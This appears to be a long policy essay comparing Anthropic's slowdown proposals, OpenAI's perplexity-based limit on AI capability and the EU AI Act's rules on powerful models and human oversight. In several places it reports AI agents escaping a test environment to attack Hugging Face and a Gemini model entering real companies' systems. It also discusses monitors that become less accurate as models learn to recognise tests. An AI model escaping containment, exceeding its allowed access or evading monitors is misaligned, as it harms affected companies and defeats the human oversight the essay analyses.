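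Outsiders cannot check the original November date, as Tech Trenches complains. But Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, which is some indirect evidence for the date. A false statement there could have led to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was rescheduled.

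According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back only some newer models, until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse. The Straits Times reported more broadly that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", but Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, also dates their release to that month. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does not slow recursive self-improvement, since the developer can still use the model in its own research.

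### What a pause would buy

How much a slowdown helps depends on how fast supervision improves in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every 4 months, close to the rate METR has measured for the length of tasks AI can do, and supervision doubles every 12 months. In a year, capability grows eightfold and supervision twofold, so the ratio of capability to supervision grows fourfold. If capability then stopped growing, supervision would need two years to grow fourfold and restore the original ratio.

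Developers would have to slow capability growth to a third of its current rate to stop the ratio from growing. On the same assumptions, a complete stop of six weeks would undo three weeks of the ratio's growth, and Anthropic's delay was far from a complete stop. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait would make supervision about 27% better when superintelligence arrived.

The result changes a great deal if supervision research itself needs newer models:

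| During the pause | Time for supervision to double | Pause needed to undo one year |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision research continues as before | 12 months | 2 years |
| It loses half its speed without newer models | 24 months | 4 years |
| It cannot progress at all without newer models | Never | No pause is long enough |
| Developers move enough staff and chips to it to double its speed | 6 months | 1 year |

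Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal for a pause fits the third row. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers could now make good use of a year or two, which is plausible because today's models fail in the ways researchers want to understand. But researchers will probably run the most informative experiments first, and a pause long enough to satisfy MIRI would have to continue long after those were done.

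In his 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, described a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety work but too weak to overcome the measures people use to control them. Capability restraint, his term for slowing or stopping development when safety requires it, could let developers spend longer at that stage. Developers who stop too early get little help from the systems, while those who stop too late can't trust the help they get.

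Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated alignment research suggests that current models may have entered this range for problems with a clear score. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents can already get past poor controls. The range may therefore be narrow, and its upper limit depends on how good the controls are. This supports Amodei's combination of slower progress and better security, but not the lengths of time he proposes.

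### The cost of acting alone, and China

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

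The November measures seem to have cost much less. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The measures were also modest, since the 14-day delay is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei would impose by law. A company can probably afford small steps by itself, but not the ones that would gain a year, which is why he argues for legislation.

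A US law would not bind Chinese developers, but it might still slow them, contrary to the common fear that they would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of their speed depends on American progress. Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models, copy methods that US companies have shown to work, and sometimes obtain secrets. The article puts them 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely.

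If US companies only delayed their releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the US lead might hardly change. Limits on how US companies do research, such as Amodei's waiting period, would use up some of the lead. Even if Chinese progress did not slow, a four-month delay would leave the United States two or three months ahead. A two-year delay would be longer than any of these estimates of the lead.

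Amodei would combine the slowdown with strict controls on chip exports to China and talks on safety. Lifland thinks this order is wrong. He would first pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. His plan depends much more on Chinese cooperation, but it also follows from his belief that the work needs many years. Someone who thinks one or two years would be enough has less reason to take that risk.

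### Whether the rules would favour Anthropic

Rules that a company proposes for its own industry may be designed to keep competitors out. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, could afford embedded evaluators, government tests and a two- or three-month wait. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to a product launch or funding round, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

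A fair reply to the first point is that the law would exempt small companies only until their models were nearly as capable as the leaders', and by then their models could do similar harm. Other parts of the proposal go against Anthropic's interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the rules.

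A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier been promoting in Congress makes the company's intentions look less clear. Politico reported on the bill in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reports. An Anthropic policy official said soon afterwards that the company would revise the part about state law.

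The damage from the Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below that threshold. Part 2 would let officials act much earlier, but it is an outline that names no bill or sponsor. Legislators would still have to decide how large a risk is unacceptable, and that decision could bring the law close to either version.

### Whether the measures are too weak

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state law and liability and supports the idea of risk assessments, but he doubts that the rules would force a reluctant company to do anything. Leading developers already write risk reports and test their models. A company that cared little about safety could produce a meaningless report that met the legal requirements. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and another that it actually follows.

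He is more hopeful about embedded evaluators, but he thinks the first ones have not seen everything an employee would, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, so the public has to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. Even so, METR produced an estimate that outsiders could not have made, and the estimate was awkward for a company accused of moving too fast.

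Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Their proposal is stricter than the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a ban that could be lifted under certain conditions.

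Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country took part. In that case, Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply, so his answer would depend on how he weighs the benefits of AI against his confidence that people can build it safely. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost that confidence. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident or how he would find out that he was wrong. Until Amodei names the evidence that would change his mind, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company is keeping the promise.

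## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence

Amodei wants developers to have more time to make AI safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that more time might not be enough, because humans may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI published the piece on the same day as Amodei's Part 2.

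OpenAI proposes two principles for safety standards that all leading developers would share. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

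MIRI's case for a halt depends on developers failing to give AI the aims they intend. Altman and Brockman assume that developers succeed, so rejecting MIRI's premise does not refute their argument. They also fear a milder outcome, in which people stop deciding their own future, which could happen without anyone being harmed.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that the company published as its author's own view, describes how competition could end human control of commerce. Aguirre expects executives to feel the same pressure, but the lecture describes it acting on the whole economy. If companies run by AI outperform rivals that combine people with AI, managers everywhere stop intervening, and control passes to machines that may serve people very well.

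### A limit on capability that depends on supervision

The proposal combines the two diagnoses. It limits what AI can do, as the capability diagnosis recommends, but the limit depends on how well people can supervise it. One could write it as

C_AI(t) ≤ H(t) + M(t)

where C_AI is again the capability of AI systems, H is human ability, and M is the margin by which society lets AI exceed it. Someone who blames weak supervision would expect M to keep growing as monitoring improves. Someone who blames capability itself would expect M to stop growing at some point, and the limit would then become a halt. Both could support the proposal while disagreeing about how large M will ever safely be. Altman and Brockman accept that the answer might rule out superintelligence, since they would rather never build it than give up human control.

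NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. He wrote that society would soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. Researchers can help with monitorability and alignment, but society's decision depends partly on how people want to live.

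Human ability is hard to define for this purpose. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, a forum post, criticizes test designers for treating "human performance" as a single value, although people differ enormously in ability, knowledge and experience. A limit based on the best mathematicians would be much looser than one based on the average voter. AI's abilities are also uneven, and nobody proposes weakening chess programs, although they beat every grandmaster.

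Altman and Brockman don't say whether H means people working alone or people using AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. If H includes people using AI, every improvement in AI could raise the limit, and the limit might never stop anyone.

### Relying on experts one cannot check

People already rely on experts whose work they cannot follow. A patient having knee surgery cannot judge the surgeon's technique but can refuse the operation, ask another surgeon to review the plan, and find out within a few months whether the knee bends. An airline passenger who cannot land a plane still decides where to go, and can usually trust the pilot because the pilot shares the risk of a crash.

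Governments have controlled whole scientific projects in this way. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, uses the Manhattan Project to argue that intelligence alone does not bring power. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's almost $2 billion cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The physicists could not have built a bomb without those plants, so officials could control the project without being able to check the physics.

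People can therefore control an expert they don't understand, but only if they have some other check, such as judging the results, getting a second opinion or threatening to stop using the expert. A superintelligence could weaken all three. People couldn't tell within a few months whether its 40-year economic plan was good. A second AI could review the plan, but a copy of the first might make the same mistakes. And a hospital that had dismissed its doctors could hardly threaten to stop using the AI that replaced them.

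A perfectly aligned system would presumably try to keep people in control by explaining their options. Whether that works depends on the decision. Suppose the system has designed two national power grids that no engineer fully understands. If it can truthfully tell ministers that one is cheaper and the other less likely to fail, they have a real choice. If it can tell them only that they would prefer the first grid if they understood both, they must either trust it or ignore it, and they are not in control even if it looks after them well.

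A system beyond human understanding is beyond human control only if people have also given up or lost the means to overrule it. Altman and Brockman write "may," which is about as strong a claim as the argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit a system's authority rather than its intelligence, but a limit on capability would protect people better against a system that could gain authority by hacking or persuasion.

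### How perplexity works

A shared limit on AI intelligence requires a common way to measure it. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", used alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November with years of its own measurements.

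During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of text or code. It gives every possible token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how well it does on average:

log-perplexity = average of −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was nearly certain of the right token, −log p is close to zero. If the right token surprised it, −log p is large. Lower scores are therefore better.

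Suppose a model has read the code "for i in" and has to predict the next three tokens:

| Correct token | Probability the model gave it | −log p (natural logarithm) | −log p (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| ( | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| n | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.77** | **1.11** |

The log-perplexity is 0.77 or 1.11, depending on the base of the logarithm. Perplexity is the base raised to the log-perplexity, which is about 2.15 either way. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

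The base-2 values are also lengths in bits. A program that compressed the code using this model's predictions could in principle store the three tokens in about 3.3 bits. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a "compressor".

He reports these scores for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | What the models could do | Perplexity if the logarithm is natural | Perplexity if it is base 2 |
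|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects important new abilities | 1.97–2.01 | 1.60–1.62 |

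Pachocki does not state the base, so the last two columns give both possibilities. The test data come from OpenAI's own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training so that a model could not score well by memorising it.

### Why Pachocki wants to track it

Most tests of AI stop being useful once models score nearly full marks. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely out of date by GPT-4, but developers can keep measuring perplexity. Pachocki also thinks perplexity tracks the source of new abilities. He believes pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, which later training and prompting draw out.

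More efficient training methods improve a model's perplexity score, so a limit on perplexity would cover those gains, while a cap on computing power would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considered perplexity much better than computing power for this reason, though possibly not exactly the right measure for pacing.

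Pachocki worries most that AI will soon discover such methods itself. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to the model that scored about 0.76, which then began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't progress fast enough to keep up.

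Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while AI researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a training method works. Pachocki acknowledges the difference but replies that people have often missed simple improvements for years. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. So the figures he published show little of the acceleration he fears from automation.

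### Stopping until monitoring improves

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which had become less informative with Astra. Altman and Brockman also want the decision on when developers may cross the first limit to depend on how well AI can be monitored.

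Suppose the first limit were 0.70. Developers can measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining, so a company could stop training a model when it reached 0.70 instead of discovering after training that it was too capable. The company could keep using that model, including for research on monitoring. Once a new kind of monitor had met the agreed standard, pretraining could continue to the next limit, perhaps 0.65.

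Amodei's waiting period could end even if nobody had learned anything useful, whereas Pachocki's limit would stay in place until monitoring improved enough. If it never did, the limit would amount to a halt.

The choice of milestone therefore matters at least as much as the choice of limit. Suppose a monitor has to catch 95% of the sabotage that testers plant in the work of models at 0.70. Developers would then rely on a monitor that passed for models at 0.66, which might misbehave in ways the testers had not thought of. Pachocki expects models at 0.68 to 0.70 to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests, so a monitor could become less accurate just when developers began to depend on it.

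Repeating the test at every improvement of 0.01 would reduce this problem, because developers would never rely on the monitor for models far beyond those they had tested it on. MIRI would probably still object that a system may behave differently once it has the power to take over. Small improvements in perplexity can also bring large changes in ability, as OpenAI found with mathematics.

### Weaknesses of the measure

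The most serious weakness is that perplexity does not reflect most improvements made after pretraining. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. Pachocki agrees that this kind of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

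A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but permitted the reasoning models.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem. If the main model was trained in persistence and cooperation only after pretraining, perplexity would hardly have distinguished it from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that did much less damage.

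Pachocki would presumably reply that later training only draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, so a limit on perplexity also limits how capable the model can become. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the limit hard to set. Developers would need to know in advance what they could eventually get out of a model with a given score, and it took them years to find out with GPT-4. Pachocki himself says nobody could be sure beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. He wants developers to use other measurements as well, and the limit would have to rely heavily on them.

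Scores from different laboratories may not be comparable, because developers train on different data and split text into tokens differently. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a technical note, warns that changing the set of possible tokens can by itself lower the score. In the earlier example, another developer's software might split "range" into "ran" and "ge". If the model is certain that "ge" follows "ran", the extra token adds nothing to the total but increases the number of tokens from three to four. The log-perplexity falls from 0.77 to 0.58, although the model is no better at predicting the code. This drop is most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results.

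Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code like OpenAI's will do well on OpenAI's test, even if it is worse at everything else. Pachocki believes developers could find fair ways to compare models if they agreed to be open about their measurements. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between models from the same developer matter most at first, and these are easier. However, he notes that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens.

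No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables. Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. If this minimum is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has eliminated half of its avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same model has eliminated 22%. Pachocki expects that smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so limits spaced evenly in log-perplexity would not allow equal increases in capability.

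OpenAI's scores changed little for several years and then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. If Ord is right, the chart is weak evidence that progress suddenly accelerated and a poor basis for deciding where to set the next limit.

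A formal limit would also give developers a reason to manipulate the score. A company could leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining so that its model did badly on the test, and teach it those skills afterwards. An independent organisation could make this harder by testing every developer's models on varied text that it kept secret.

Even with these improvements, perplexity would not measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Pachocki gives no human score for comparison, and one would not help much, since guessing the next token of a program is a poor test of whether someone could supervise the model that wrote it. Perplexity can show that one model predicts better than another, but people would still have to judge how much of that improvement they could safely control.

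### A limit without a number, a date or an enforcer

Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Neither did Altman and Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that their essay does not explain who would check whether developers complied or what would happen to those that did not. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

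OpenAI would already have passed a limit of 0.80, while a limit of 0.50 might not affect anyone for years. The company could have proposed a provisional number, as Aguirre did for computing power, and let others argue about it.

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements because they do not have its code. Embedded evaluators could check the measurements from inside the company, but a shared limit would require similar access to every developer. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

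Other companies were unenthusiastic. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The comparison problem is a serious obstacle to a shared limit. The accuracy point matters less, because a model can make factual mistakes and still be very good at hacking. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

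Ajeya Cotra of METR was more enthusiastic. She called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would follow OpenAI. Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. This is a strong objection to any limit that assumes developers know how much further they can safely go, but a weaker one to stopping at the present level, where people have some experience of what the models can do.

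OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement three years earlier. In May 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a yearly limit on how much the capability of the best models could grow, with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Perplexity would suit a yearly limit fairly well, because an inspector could compare each company's new models with its own older ones. The limit would also let the company with the best model stay ahead, which its rivals might not accept.

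In 2026, Altman instead connected Pachocki's idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. The Accord commits the companies to develop safety standards, so they could discuss a limit under it, but they would have no way to enforce one. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. It also cites a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI, had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown.

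Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause weakened the company's competitive position, and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A voluntary limit would leave a cautious company with much the same problem, because a competitor could refuse to join or report a misleading score. Business Standard concludes that governments would have to decide how to enforce such rules and whether to apply them across borders.

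## The EU AI Act: separate rules for powerful models and for human oversight

When Altman and Amodei were asking for new rules in late 2026, the European Union had already begun to enforce some. Its 2024 AI Act addresses the dangers of capability and of weak human supervision in separate chapters. Article 51 singles out the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and uses the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of capability. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, however capable the systems are.

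### What each rule requires

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

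The provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, then has four extra duties under Article 55:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

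Article 51 uses capability to decide which models carry extra duties, but those duties are mostly supervision. A developer that carries them out may train a model with 10^27 FLOP. The nearest thing to a stopping rule is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the Code's requirement that signatories continue developing or using a model only if they determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but each company makes that judgement about its own models.

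Article 14 starts from the use of a system. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the main high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

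- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Most of this list concerns the understanding gap. Article 14 addresses the speed gap only indirectly, by requiring that oversight be effective and suit the system's risks and autonomy. It sets no limit on how fast a system may act, so a provider could supply a working stop button that nobody could press in time. Regulators would then have to argue about whether people could "effectively" oversee the system.

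### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

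Article 14, which deals with human oversight, does not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

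The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's misconfigured tests have become the first hard case for the Act. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, and that month it asked the companies for more information. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it had not found a breach or fined anyone.

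The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to do much of their reading, so the unit will probably depend heavily on what companies tell it.

### A coding agent under both rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it. A bank builds a coding agent on the model and lets the agent change the bank's internal software.

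The developer has all the Article 55 duties. For example, it has to assess whether the model could carry out cyberattacks and reduce that risk. The bank has no duties under Article 14, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. Its agent could change thousands of files a night, and the AI Act would not require anyone to review the changes, although banking rules might.

If the bank uses the same agent to rank job applicants, Article 14 will apply from December 2027. A much weaker program that ranked applicants would have to meet the same requirements.

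| Use of the agent | Article 55 duties for the model's developer | Article 14 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a bank's internal software | Yes | No |
| Ranks the bank's job applicants | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Writes the software, but runs on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the model's tested abilities or a Commission decision bring it in | No |
| Writes training code for the developer, on a model nobody outside can use | Disputed | No |

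The case in which the bank's agent writes software shows the gap between the two rules. The law requires someone to study the model, but it requires human oversight of the system only in listed uses, so a capable agent with wide access needs no overseer in an unlisted use. Neither rule would cover Knight Capital's router, which was far too simple for Article 51 and was used for share trading, which is not on the high-risk list. Financial regulators do have their own rules for share trading.

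Article 55 may narrow the gap a little. A developer required to reduce the risk of cyberattacks might monitor how customers use its model and could notice the bank's agent probing systems it should not access. But the developer would be looking for large-scale harm, not an error that corrupts one bank's accounts.

### Models used only inside the laboratory

The last row of the table matters most for the Hugging Face case, because the model that did most of the damage was only for internal use. Several provisions seem to exclude such models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* adds that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential to a product or service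 or affects people's rights.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the exclusion is narrower than it looks. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. On this reading, the law would cover a model that the company had turned into a working agent for its staff, but not a bare model on a researcher's computer.

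The Act separately exempts systems that serve only scientific research, and Pistillo thinks this exception should not cover AI that helps to build the next commercial model. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at developing or scaling up a product. On this reading, the exception would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not an agent that speeds up work on the next product.

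The argument is careful, but a court might not accept it. It stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", as Pistillo concedes, and judges don't have to read an AI law like a chemicals law. The argument also requires some connection with the EU. If staff in California use an internal agent and nobody in Europe uses its output, the Act probably doesn't apply, however capable the agent is.

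A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This would let the Commission act after an escape but would do little to prevent one, because a developer would have no duty to build a secure test environment until the model had already broken out of it.

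The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a stronger argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, so a company that sells a model may have to answer for how it tested that model beforehand. The argument is harder to make for a model the company never sells.

The exclusion for testing might not apply, because Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, so a court would have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the agents get out. The answer also matters to Google. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a Google security test.

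### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Like the advocates of compute caps, EU lawmakers based their threshold on training compute, which developers know before a model is finished. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made at the time.

Better algorithms weaken the measure every year. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a developer in December 2026, two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act, could match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP while using about 6 × 10^23, or a sixteenth as much. The law would not presume that the new model posed systemic risk, even though it was equally capable.

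The measure also omits the computation a model uses after training, such as when it reasons about a customer's problem, though it does include reinforcement learning, which perplexity mostly fails to capture. Two companies could run the same model, one for a few seconds per task and the other for hours, and the total under the law would be the same. It would also be the same for one agent as for the 700 that attacked Hugging Face together.

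Article 51 has two remedies. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, provided it notices the model. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware.

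It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the Commission should lower it as algorithms improve, because equally dangerous models will take less compute to train. But the Act aims at the most advanced models of the day. As more companies pass the threshold, the Commission could reasonably raise it to keep the group small, and models as dangerous as those covered today would then lose their extra duties. Someone who thinks the danger comes from capability itself should find this alarming, because a model does not become safer when a rival builds a better one. Raising the threshold is easier to defend if the danger comes from weak supervision, provided people have learned to supervise the older models in the meantime.

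### Whether human overseers do what the law expects

Article 14 relies on people who can override a system to do so at the right moments. Governments have relied on this for years, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in public administration and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human in charge, who then takes the blame for its errors.

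Human oversight can fail because people defer to the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

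People also override algorithms badly. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where the default recommendation for defendants with low or moderate risk scores was release without money bail. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The judges had the power to override that Article 14 requires, and their use of it added bias.

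The evidence that people trust machines blindly is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype. Civil servants did not show this pattern, but they may have been unusually alert because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

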